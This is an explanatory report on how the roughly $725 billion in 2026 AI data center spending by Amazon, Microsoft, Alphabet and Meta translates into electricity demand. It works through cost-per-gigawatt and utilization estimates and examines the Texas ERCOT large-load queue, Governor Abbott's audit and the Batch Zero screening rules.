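# Power grid strain from the $725 billion AI data center buildout of 2026

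## What is the $725 billion, and what did the May 2026 reports say?

In late April 2026, the four American companies leading the construction of artificial intelligence (AI) data centers planned as much as $725 billion in combined capital spending for the year, most of it for those data centers. The companies are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram). The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Those that train and run AI models need a great deal of electricity for their chips and cooling equipment. Reports in May said that the buildout was outpacing the electricity supply.

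The spending figure comes from the companies' own statements and is easy to check, but the claim about electricity came without any electricity figures, so it is harder to check.

### How four forecasts became one number

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and network equipment. Large listed companies usually tell investors each quarter how much capex they expect for the year, a forecast called guidance. All four hyperscalers reported first-quarter results on April 29, 2026, and the Financial Times added up their guidance. The total was $725 billion, 77% above the 2025 record of $410 billion. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech’s AI spending plans rise to $725bn*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) repeated the total and credited the Financial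 Times.

The $725 billion total uses the upper end of each company's plan: $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion each for Microsoft and Alphabet, and $145 billion for Meta. Only Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, of $180–190 billion (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026) and $125–145 billion (Meta, 2026). With the lower ends, the total is $695 billion. Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) correctly puts "as much as" before the number.

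Little of the $725 billion was new that evening. Amazon had announced its $200 billion in February, up from $128 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026), and did not change it in April. Alphabet added $5 billion to cover investment tied to its purchase of Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centers. Meta added $10 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive. Microsoft's $190 billion was the surprise, since analysts had forecast an average of $152 billion.

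Microsoft's $190 billion figure covers calendar year 2026, so it can be added to the other three. It could be mistaken for a fiscal-year figure, because Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave the figure on a call about the third quarter of fiscal 2026. But on that call Microsoft (2026) explicitly tied it to "calendar year 2026", and Hood used the calendar year again in July and October. The quarterly figures also fit the calendar year. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion from January to March, $41 billion from April to June and $45.2 billion from July to September, and in October it expected to spend over $50 billion in the last three months. These add up to a little more than $168 billion, which matches the full-year figure of about $170 billion that Hood gave in October.

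### What the money buys

Most of the $725 billion goes to computers. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the first quarter went to short-lived assets, chiefly CPUs and GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). The rest went to assets that last fifteen years or more, such as data center sites. Alphabet spent 60% of its technical infrastructure money on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment.

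Higher prices for parts such as memory chips also increase the total without increasing electricity demand. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion to more expensive components. Some of the new servers also replace old ones, so they add less to electricity demand than the same servers would in a new building. Hood listed the replacement of worn-out servers among the uses competing for Microsoft's new supply.

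The $725 billion includes spending on things other than American AI data centers and leaves out some spending on them. Amazon accounts for much of the excess. It described its $200 billion as spending "across Amazon" on AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites, and a company-wide figure also includes warehouses. Most of the money goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, chief executive Andy Jassy said on a call covered by GeekWire, but the exact share is unclear. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending, put the AWS share for July to September at over 73%, but its dollar amounts, $51.1 billion out of $78.7 billion, give 65%. The difference may come from leases that only one of the totals includes. The AWS share also differs slightly from the data center share, because Amazon allocates its servers among its businesses by use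 and counts some of them under retail.

The total also covers spending worldwide. Microsoft announced new data center investments on four continents in the first quarter alone, and data centers in Europe or Asia put no load on American grids.

Leases can have the opposite effect, because a hyperscaler that rents a data center instead of building it may not have to count it in capex. Accountants treat a lease much like a purchase, and call it a "finance lease", if it runs for the major part of the asset's useful life (in practice about three-quarters). Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease to its capex on the day the lease starts, while Meta adds only the principal, as it repays it. Microsoft's capex excludes "operating leases", which are closer to ordinary rent.

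On July 29, Microsoft (2026) lowered its 2026 capex figure from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing its plans. The company had raised the estimated useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's estimated life instead of all of it, so many future leases no longer count as finance leases and drop out of the capex figure. The data centers will still draw as much power as before.

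Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Others are funding the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capex. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The $725 billion covers only four companies, so it omits what Oracle, CoreWeave and other builders spend for themselves.

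### The plans by the end of October

The April figure was soon out of date. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans over the summer. Meta raised the bottom of its range in July and again in October (Meta, 2026).

| Plan for 2026, in $ billion | April 29 | Late July | October 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
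| Meta | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Using April's definitions, the top of the range for planned spending rose by roughly $30 billion between April and October, to about $755 billion. The reported increase was only $15 billion because Microsoft changed its lease accounting, which lowered the October figure by $15 billion.

By October 30 the four had already spent over $515 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, including more than $210 billion from July to September. Subtracting $515 billion from the guidance doesn't give an exact fourth-quarter figure, because Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases. Still, spending is clearly running at about the planned rate. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon reaffirmed its figure on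 October 29, even though its spending had pushed its free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) far below zero.

Microsoft was the exception. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), dated October 28, Hood cut the year's figure by $5 billion, to about $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity, including rented GPU capacity. Hood expected those deliveries in the first half of 2027, so the cut is a postponement. The cut is weak evidence about the grid, because a late data center may be waiting for chips or builders as easily as for a power connection.

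Even so, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely that year.

### Where the claim about the grid came from

The Cool Down, an environmental news site, published an article in May 2026 on the claim that AI spending was "outrunning the power grid". Drawing on another website, Blocknow, the article reported that cloud capacity was tight, memory chips were in short supply and the hyperscalers planned to spend enormous sums. Its claim about the grid was an inference from those facts, with no electricity figure to support it.

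The reported facts are consistent with the earnings calls. Hood told investors that Microsoft expected to "remain constrained at least through 2026". Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on its call that the company was short of computing power in the near term and that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it had been able to meet demand. Microsoft and Meta blamed component prices for part of their higher spending.

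On a cloud company's earnings call, "capacity" means computers that are installed and ready for customers, while in the power industry it means what plants can generate or lines can carry. A shortage of computers is a sign of a shortage of electricity only if a lack of electricity is delaying the computers, and in April Hood pointed mostly to other causes. When Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how Microsoft would get past its physical constraints, Hood replied that part of the job was bringing capacity online, but that much of it was a shorter-term matter of putting CPUs, GPUs and storage in place. The memory shortage, if anything, counts against inferring a power shortage, because servers that Microsoft cannot get draw no power.

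The April results included some hints about electricity. Meta blamed competition for land, power and skilled workers, alongside component costs, according to the Financial Times story in The Irish Times. Alphabet, which had just bought an energy developer, warned that energy and other running costs would weigh on its profits. Microsoft said it had added a gigawatt of data center capacity in three months and would double its footprint in two years. These remarks make a power problem plausible, but none compares what the data centers need with what the grid can supply.

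So the May claim may well be right, but the article did not show it. That would require comparing how much power the new data centers will draw, in which places and by what date, with the power plants and lines available there, and a spending figure does not include any of that information.

### One 100-megawatt data center

Reports on data centers often confuse power with energy. Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity or a plant produces it. This report measures power in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a customer who draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours, or the energy used by a customer who draws 1 GW for 1,000 hours.

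A data center that can draw at most 100 MW would use 876,000 megawatt-hours (0.88 TWh) a year if it ran at full power for all 8,760 hours, about as much as 80,000 average American homes. Real data centers rarely run at full power all year. If this one averages 70 MW, its annual use falls to 0.61 TWh, but the utility may still have to keep 100 MW available because the owner is entitled to draw it. Calculating annual energy from the 100 MW maximum would therefore overstate it by more than 40%, and planning power lines around the 70 MW average would leave them too small for the site.

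When a data center draws electricity matters as much as how much it draws. Grids store little electricity, so supply has to match demand every second, and planners size the system for peak demand, the highest load they must serve at any moment in a year or season. ("Load" means demand for electricity, or a customer that draws it. A data center of this size is a "large load", a label that usually starts at about 20 MW.) Peaks usually come on hot summer afternoons and cold winter mornings. The United States uses somewhat more than 4,000 TWh a year, an average of under 500 GW, but its summer peaks exceed 750 GW. A region can therefore have plenty of electricity for most of the year and still run short for a few dozen hours, so planners care most about how much the 100 MW data center draws during those hours.

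Who has to find power for a data center depends on where it is. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the owner would probably apply to Dominion Energy, the main local utility. Dominion owns power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and the local wires, and it sells electricity to customers. PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs the regional system, which covers Washington, DC, and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM owns no plants or lines, but it decides from minute to minute which plants run, operates the wholesale market where their owners sell power, and plans the high-voltage network.

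Regulators divide the work in a similar way. Virginia's State Corporation Commission sets the rates Dominion charges its customers and rules on the plants and lines Dominion wants to build in the state. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, including PJM's rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces standards meant to keep the grid from failing.

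The same data center near Dallas would deal with mostly different organizations. The local utility, Oncor, owns the wires but does not sell the electricity, which the data center buys from one of many competing suppliers. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, balances supply and demand and runs the market, overseen by the state's Public Utility Commission. ERCOT's grid has so few links to the rest of the country that FERC has almost no authority over its market, although NERC's standards still apply.

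The Atlanta area has no regional grid operator. Georgia Power generates, carries and sells the electricity, its parent company balances supply and demand, and the Georgia Public Service Commission decides what customers pay.

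## How much electricity does that spending require?

At about $41 billion per gigawatt, $725 billion would pay for AI data centers that can draw 17.7 GW. But some of the money buys other things, and estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. Allowing for both gives a range of 9 to 19 GW worldwide, with a reasonable middle estimate of about 13 GW. Data centers with 13 GW of capacity would use roughly 80 TWh a year, compared with 485 TWh for all the world's data centers in 2025.

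### What a gigawatt costs

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that a 200 MW campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion. Of that, $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building, and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, such as substations and the grid connection. Five such campuses would total one gigawatt and cost $41 billion. The estimate doesn't appear to include power plants.

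The gigawatt in this estimate is the power of the whole site, including cooling and other overhead. A campus that draws 200 MW has about 167 MW left for computers, enough for about 1,170 Nvidia GB300 racks (cabinets of servers) at 142 kW each.

The equipment cost is less certain than it looks from the rack count. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh also arrived at $5.6 billion, but by assuming that AI hardware costs $40 million per megawatt and uses 70% of the campus's 200 MW. If hardware at that price used all 167 MW available for computing, it would cost $6.7 billion, and a gigawatt would cost $46 billion.

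Industry estimates of the cost per gigawatt of data center capacity run from $35 billion to $60 billion. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia had said $50–60 billion. The chairman of Foxconn, a large manufacturer of AI servers, put the cost at up to $47 billion for data centers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bernstein and Foxconn also gave costs per rack, which allow a rough breakdown.

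| Estimate | Nvidia racks | Total, $ billion per GW | Computers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | GB200 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | GB300 | 41 | 28 | 13 |
| Foxconn | Vera Rubin | 47 | 32 | 15 |

The three roughly agree on the cost of the building and its power equipment, and differ almost entirely on the cost of the computers. Each newer type of rack costs more per gigawatt, so the same budget buys fewer gigawatts as companies move to newer chips. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia's higher figure reflected the cost of such future racks, and Foxconn's figure supports that. Part of the gap may also come from whether a gigawatt refers to computing power or site power. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $49 billion per gigawatt of computing power, close to the bottom of Nvidia's range.

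### From dollars to gigawatts

At $41 billion per gigawatt, $725 billion would pay for 17.7 GW of data centers. This estimate assumes that all the money goes into new data centers, that prices match those behind the $41 billion figure, and that the data centers open as the companies pay for them, none of which is quite true.

Amazon's spending outside its cloud business is the easiest part to remove. If AWS accounts for 65–73% of Amazon's $200 billion, the rest is about $60 billion. Ordinary cloud servers should stay in the calculation even if they don't run AI models, because they also draw power.

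Higher component prices are harder to account for. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion in spending to them, or 13%. The other companies buy many of the same parts, so a similar share of their data center spending probably went to higher prices. In an April 2026 report, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy data and projections, expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

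Removing this 13% is right only if the $41 billion reflects the older, lower prices. Otherwise, the increase would be counted twice. The $41 billion probably does reflect the older prices, at least in part, because Van Nieuwerburgh's total was the same in September as in March, before Microsoft announced the increase.

New servers that replace old ones add little to demand. Servers typically last five or six years, so many of those replaced in 2026 date from around 2020. The four companies and Oracle spent only about $97 billion on everything in 2020, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, so replacements are unlikely to dominate the 2026 budget. They could still cost more than the originals did, since AI servers are much more expensive per megawatt than ordinary ones. A 10% deduction for replacements is a guess.

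Some of the money also pays for sites that will open in 2027 or later. If spending were flat, earlier payments for sites opening in 2026 would offset this. But spending is up 77% in a year, so the payments for future sites are larger than those earlier ones. This mainly affects buildings, about a third of the cost, because companies tend to buy servers shortly before switching them on. If a third of the building money is early payment, the deduction is again about 10%.

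| Spending counted | $ billion | GW at $41 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| Full total | 725 | 17.7 |
| Without Amazon's other businesses | 665 | 16.2 |
| Also without higher component prices (13%) | 579 | 14.1 |
| Also without replacements (10%, assumed) | 521 | 12.7 |
| Also without early payments (10%, assumed) | 469 | 11.4 |

If the $41 billion already includes the higher component prices, the last line rises to about 13 GW. The range of 9 to 19 GW comes from combining these deductions with the other cost estimates. At the low end, a gigawatt costs $60 billion and every deduction applies except the one for component prices, which a figure that high would already include. At the high end, a gigawatt costs $35 billion and only spending on Amazon's other businesses is deducted.

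Leases could push the companies' new demand above even the high end. When a hyperscaler rents a building that does not count in its capex, that capex covers only the computers, about $28 billion per gigawatt on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, so the same capex can add more demand.

Microsoft's construction offers a rough check. The company added about 1 GW from January to March. If it kept up that pace all year, its $170–190 billion in spending would come to $43–48 billion per gigawatt, including replacements, price increases and early payments. At that rate, the $665 billion would add 14 to 16 GW, somewhat above the middle estimate. But this calculation uses only one quarter of data, and Microsoft's gigawatt may include rented buildings.

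Microsoft's split between computers and buildings also fits the model. Computing equipment takes up 68% of the budget for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Microsoft spent about two-thirds of its capex on short-lived equipment early in the year and roughly three-quarters from July to September, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase, and the change in lease accounting may explain some of the rest.

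### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

If the data centers draw 70% of their maximum power on average, 17.7 GW of capacity would use about 108 TWh a year (17.7 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.7). The middle estimate of 13 GW gives 80 TWh, and the range of 9 to 19 GW gives 55 to 117 TWh.

Some sources count only the power that the computers use, not the overhead for cooling and other needs. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power that reaches the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh used 1.2, so each megawatt of computing needs another 0.2 MW for cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used 1.14 in its model of a data center with 1 GW of computing power, so the site can draw 1.14 GW from the grid.

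The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

| Utilization | 17.7 GW is site power | 17.7 GW is computing power, PUE 1.14 | 17.7 GW is computing power, PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93 TWh | 106 TWh | 112 TWh |
| 70% | 108 TWh | 124 TWh | 130 TWh |
| 80% | 124 TWh | 141 TWh | 149 TWh |
| 90% | 139 TWh | 159 TWh | 167 TWh |

The first column applies to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt because that gigawatt already includes cooling. Multiplying by PUE would count the cooling twice.

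Utilization is the larger uncertainty. Epoch AI used 71%, the average of four estimates collected by Tyler Norris. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that AI campuses run close to full capacity around the clock, which would put the total nearer 140 TWh. Owners have little reason to save electricity by leaving expensive chips idle. In Epoch AI's model, electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour makes up about $0.6 billion, or 7%, of the site's annual cost of about $8.5 billion, which includes a yearly share of construction and equipment costs. But a server can be busy without drawing its maximum power, and some servers are always waiting for work or repair, so 70% is a safer assumption than 90%.

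### Comparison with measured demand

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. The world used 28,600 TWh in total, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centers accounted for 1.7% of it. Their use rose by about 70 TWh, roughly a twelfth of the growth in the world's electricity use.

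That growth gives another check on the estimate for 2026. The four companies spent $410 billion in 2025. If they were responsible for half of the 70 TWh (the true share is uncertain), each $100 billion added about 9 TWh. At that rate, $725 billion would add around 60 TWh, which is toward the low end of the range. The comparison is loose because much of the growth in data centers' electricity use in 2025 came from sites that the companies had paid for in 2024.

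In April the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, with use by AI-focused centers tripling. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raises the figure to about 1,000 TWh, double the current level, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes that number to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026). Kitson and Euronews both give a rounded number, so the actual increase from 950 TWh may be small.

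Reaching 950 TWh would take an average increase of 93 TWh a year, and reaching 1,000 TWh would take 103 TWh. These increases are for all data centers worldwide, yet the four companies' 2026 spending alone could account for about 80 TWh. Either the spending will produce less demand than the calculation suggests, or the projections are too low. The IEA expected spending by the largest technology companies to jump by 75% in 2026, but it kept its projection close to the previous year's because it thought shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment made faster growth less likely in the near term. It saw more room for higher demand after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

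### Two very different figures for the United States

According to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), American data centers used more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity, up from 76 TWh in 2018. Using 200 TWh in a year means drawing an average of 23 GW.

451 Research, a market research group owned by S&P Global, has a figure almost three times as high. It put the grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025 at 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That figure cannot be an average, because drawing 64.4 GW all year would have used 564 TWh, more than the IEA's total for data centers worldwide.

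The 451 Research figure includes cryptocurrency mining and the 200 TWh figure may not, but that difference cannot explain most of the gap. Even another 100 TWh for mining would raise the average to only 34 GW.

The 64.4 GW more likely measures something close to contracted capacity, the power that utilities have agreed to make available. A new data center may use only part of this for years because, as the IEA noted, owners install servers gradually and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. A data center that has a contract for 100 MW but has filled only half its space might draw 50 MW at its peak. At 70% utilization of its installed servers, its average draw would be 35 MW, or 0.31 TWh a year.

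Applying the same proportions to 64.4 GW gives an average of 22.5 GW, almost exactly what the 200 TWh implies. Other combinations of proportions would fit that average too, so this does not prove that American data centers are half empty. Another estimate also suggests that the 64.4 GW measures capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh, citing the National Laboratory of the Rockies, put US data center capacity at about 50 GW, with another 36 GW under construction.

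Neither figure measures how much power data centers draw when demand on the whole grid peaks, but that amount must be between 23 and 64 GW. In the example above, it would be about 32 GW if every data center reached its maximum draw at the same time.

The difference also affects the conversion from dollars to electricity. The $41 billion per gigawatt pays for a site full of servers, so 70% utilization is a fair assumption. The 2025 figures suggest that average draw is only about 35% of contracted capacity. Applying 70% to the 64.4 GW would put US data center use at 395 TWh, about double the actual amount.

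451 Research expects US data centers to need 183.2 GW of grid power in 2030, up from the 117.1 GW it forecast in June 2025. If they used 35% of that capacity on average, they would consume about 560 TWh a year, some 360 TWh more than in 2025. That increase would be over 70% of the growth the IEA expects from data centers worldwide, so the forecast looks high unless a smaller share of the capacity is in use by then. Chris Taylor, the head of the battery developer GridStor, told S&P Global, "I'll take the under on the estimate", but thought that even the low end of such forecasts was "a shockingly large number".

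By coincidence, Van Nieuwerburgh also uses the number 183 GW, but for new US capacity that developers would complete by 2032. The paper compares that capacity's electricity use to that of all American homes. Running continuously, 183 GW would use about 1,600 TWh a year. It would use about 1,120 TWh at 70% utilization, and about 560 TWh if the new sites filled as slowly as existing ones seem to have.

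The middle estimate of 80 TWh would be about 2% of US electricity use if all of it were used in the United States, but some will be used elsewhere. That share is modest nationally, but data centers are concentrated in certain areas. 451 Research expects data centers in Virginia to reach 16.6 GW of grid power in 2026, 27.7% more than in 2025, and those in Texas to reach 13.5 GW, up 35.9%.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

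According to the IEA, better chips and software have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a short AI-generated text would now use less than 4 TWh of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centers use.

Total electricity use has risen anyway because people use AI more, and for tasks that take more energy. The major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. Generating video, reasoning at length, or carrying out many steps autonomously as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

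A small number of energy-intensive tasks can cancel out a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Suppose a company answers 1,000 text questions in one year, using one unit of energy for each. The next year, each text question takes a tenth of a unit, and the company handles 3,000 requests. If all of them were text questions, its energy use would fall from 1,000 units to 300. But if just 12 were agent tasks that each took 1,000 times as much energy as a text question, or 100 units, the total would rise to about 1,500 units. The IEA found the same 50% increase for AI-focused data centers in 2025, though those data centers also use energy to train new models.

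Efficiency has also had little chance to reduce electricity use because the companies are short of computers. A data center's electricity use depends on how many chips it holds and how hard they run, and a chip that finishes a task sooner can start on the next one. While customers are waiting, as Alphabet and Microsoft said they were in 2026, more efficient software lets the same data center serve more of them with about the same amount of power. Electricity use would fall only if demand for AI grew more slowly than efficiency for long enough that the companies left chips idle or stopped adding them. Amazon and Alphabet instead expect to spend more in 2027.

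## How much of the requested power will be used?

Data center developers have asked American utilities and grid operators for 1,066 GW, more than 16 times the grid power that 451 Research counted for US data centers in 2025. They will use only a fraction of it. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to about 28% of the total, according to Techstrong IT, and data centers often draw far less than their contracts allow. The new demand will still be large, and some forecasts made in 2025 have already proved too low.

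### From a request to a forecast

A utility's load forecast starts with population, the local economy and the weather. That works for homes and shops because each uses little power. A single data center can use enough to change the forecast substantially, so forecasters add large loads individually. For each request, they estimate the chance that the developer builds the site, how full it will be in a given year, and how much power it will draw when demand across the grid peaks.

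Suppose a developer requests 500 MW. The utility gives the project a 40% chance of being built, expects it to be half full in 2030, and assumes its installed equipment will run at 90% during the peak hour. The project then adds 500 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 90 MW to the 2030 forecast. Without these adjustments, the utility would add 500 MW.

The 90 MW is an average over many such projects. This site will draw either 225 MW in that hour or nothing. Averages are good enough for planning power plants across a region, but they don't help an engineer decide whether to build a substation here.

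Requests overstate demand partly because companies apply in several places for the same project. A developer who needs 500 MW and applies for it in four places adds 2,000 MW to the queues. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* described many Texas requests as "phantom" loads from hyperscalers comparing sites. A grid operator can look for duplicates in its own territory but can't easily spot an application in another state. Speculators also apply without a tenant, because a power connection raises the land's price.

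Serious developers add to the excess by applying for all the power the finished campus would use. In August 2026, 17 large Texas loads, mostly data centers, had cleared every step except the final approval to switch on. They had a combined peak of 6.6 GW but would take about five years to reach it, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

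### What is in the Texas queue

ERCOT's queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, as Latitude Media reported in *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By early April 2026, a wave of requests from Oncor, the Dallas utility, had pushed it past 410 GW, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). In an August 3 letter, Texas governor Greg Abbott put the total at about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, with data centers making up about 90% of the queue.

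Some reports, including *16万亿砸向AIDC* (陆 and 吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also put the queue at more than 1,800 projects. Abbott's letter has no project count, and ERCOT's own data point to far fewer projects. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state legislators, breaks down the large loads as of July 28 into categories that total 688 projects and 498 GW. The 1,800 figure may include smaller sites or count the phases of a project separately. The difference between 474 and 498 GW is small enough to come from different dates or definitions.

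| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Left out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

"Eligible" here means eligible for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of loads of 75 MW or more. The study takes base loads as given and calculates how much power the grid can reliably supply to each of the other loads in each year from 2028 to 2032. A dynamic model is a computer model of how a site's equipment reacts to disturbances on the grid.

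More than half of the requested power belonged to the least advanced projects, which had no qualifying study. These projects averaged 870 MW, compared with about 630 MW for the eligible ones. The eligible projects still came to about 205 GW, more than twice Texas's peak demand.

Very little of the requested power was in use. In April, 5.9 GW of the large loads in ERCOT's process were operating and another 3.2 GW had approval to switch on, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The 5.9 GW overstates the most these sites have drawn at once, because ERCOT (2026) adds up each site's highest recorded draw, and the sites reached those peaks at different times.

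### Governor Abbott's pause

Abbott (2026) told ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit all data centers in the interconnection process before letting any more advance. Any project that fails the audit must be denied a connection. Many reports called this a moratorium. Abbott did not use that word, but three days later his office described the order as a pause on all pending data center requests, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

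ERCOT applied the order even to finished sites. Its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) included a pause on switching on large data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which held up the 17 loads that needed only final approval.

The audit covers much less than the 474 GW in the headlines. ERCOT officials told the commission they would examine 250 to 300 projects, with about 200 GW of demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). These are the projects in Batch Zero. A separate review of effects on communities includes sites as small as 25 MW. In April ERCOT knew of about 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines too small for Batch Zero, with a combined demand of almost 8.8 GW.

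Few of Abbott's questions would reveal whether a project is real. They cover public subsidies, water, noise, on-site power plants and ownership. Information about owners could expose duplicates, and a site with its own power plant may need less from the grid. ERCOT's own check, planned before the order, is more directly relevant to the forecast. It requires developers and utilities to submit documents and sworn statements showing that each project meets the conditions for its place in Batch Zero.

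ERCOT had not published any results from its audit by the start of December, so the share of projects that fail is still unknown. It missed its August 7 deadline for classifying projects and issued conditional classifications on September 3. Developers had three business days to dispute them, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). On December 1, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step to complete before final classification. ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10.

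BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, warned in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 6.6 GW that was ready to switch on is a better guide to the immediate effect, and those sites would have drawn only part of that power in their first year. The pause could affect planning more, because ERCOT said that it would miss the April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study and that its long-term load forecast might also be late.

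### Do deposits and screening rules work?

Utilities try to screen out requests for projects that are unlikely to be built by asking developers for money and proof. Texas made some of these demands law in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires disclosures for loads of 75 MW or more. AEP Texas, which serves much of the south and west of the state, asks developers for a study fee, construction money up front, evidence that they can pay, and proof that they control the site. They must also disclose overlapping requests for the same project.

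Proof of site control stops a speculator who has no land, but not a hyperscaler that has bought land in four states. The disclosure rule targets duplicate requests but depends on honest answers. Deposits, like proof of site control, work better against speculators than against hyperscalers. A hypothetical deposit of $50,000 per megawatt would come to $50 million for a 1 GW request. That is a large sum for a small land developer, but only about 0.1% of the $41 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a gigawatt of AI data centers costs. A company spending that much could easily pay extra deposits to keep its options open.

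Refunds weaken the filter further, since a developer who gets the deposit back after withdrawing loses only the use of the money for a while. As of August, the commission had not decided whether Batch Zero developers' deposits were refundable, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

Batch Zero is the best evidence so far of how much requested power screening removes. Its paperwork requirements excluded 294 GW, or 59% of the requested power. The excluded share was larger at Oncor, where about 44 GW of a pipeline of nearly 300 GW qualified, according to Utility Dive.

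The rules still let in far more than at least one outside analyst expected. In June the energy data company Enverus predicted that Batch Zero would include 55 projects with 21.7 GW (Haubert, 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). Six weeks later ERCOT counted 326 eligible projects with more than nine times as much power. Enverus had looked at only 197 projects, and the audit may narrow the gap because ERCOT's count was preliminary. But many developers evidently produced the required studies in time.

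Projects left out of Batch Zero also stay in the queue and can try again in the next batch, which ERCOT plans to start around June 2027. The queue grew from about 438 GW in June, when the commission approved the Batch Zero rules, to 474 GW in August, so the rules have not visibly discouraged new requests. A proper test of the rules would compare how many screened and unscreened projects eventually open, but hardly any have had time to do so.

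### What independent forecasters expect

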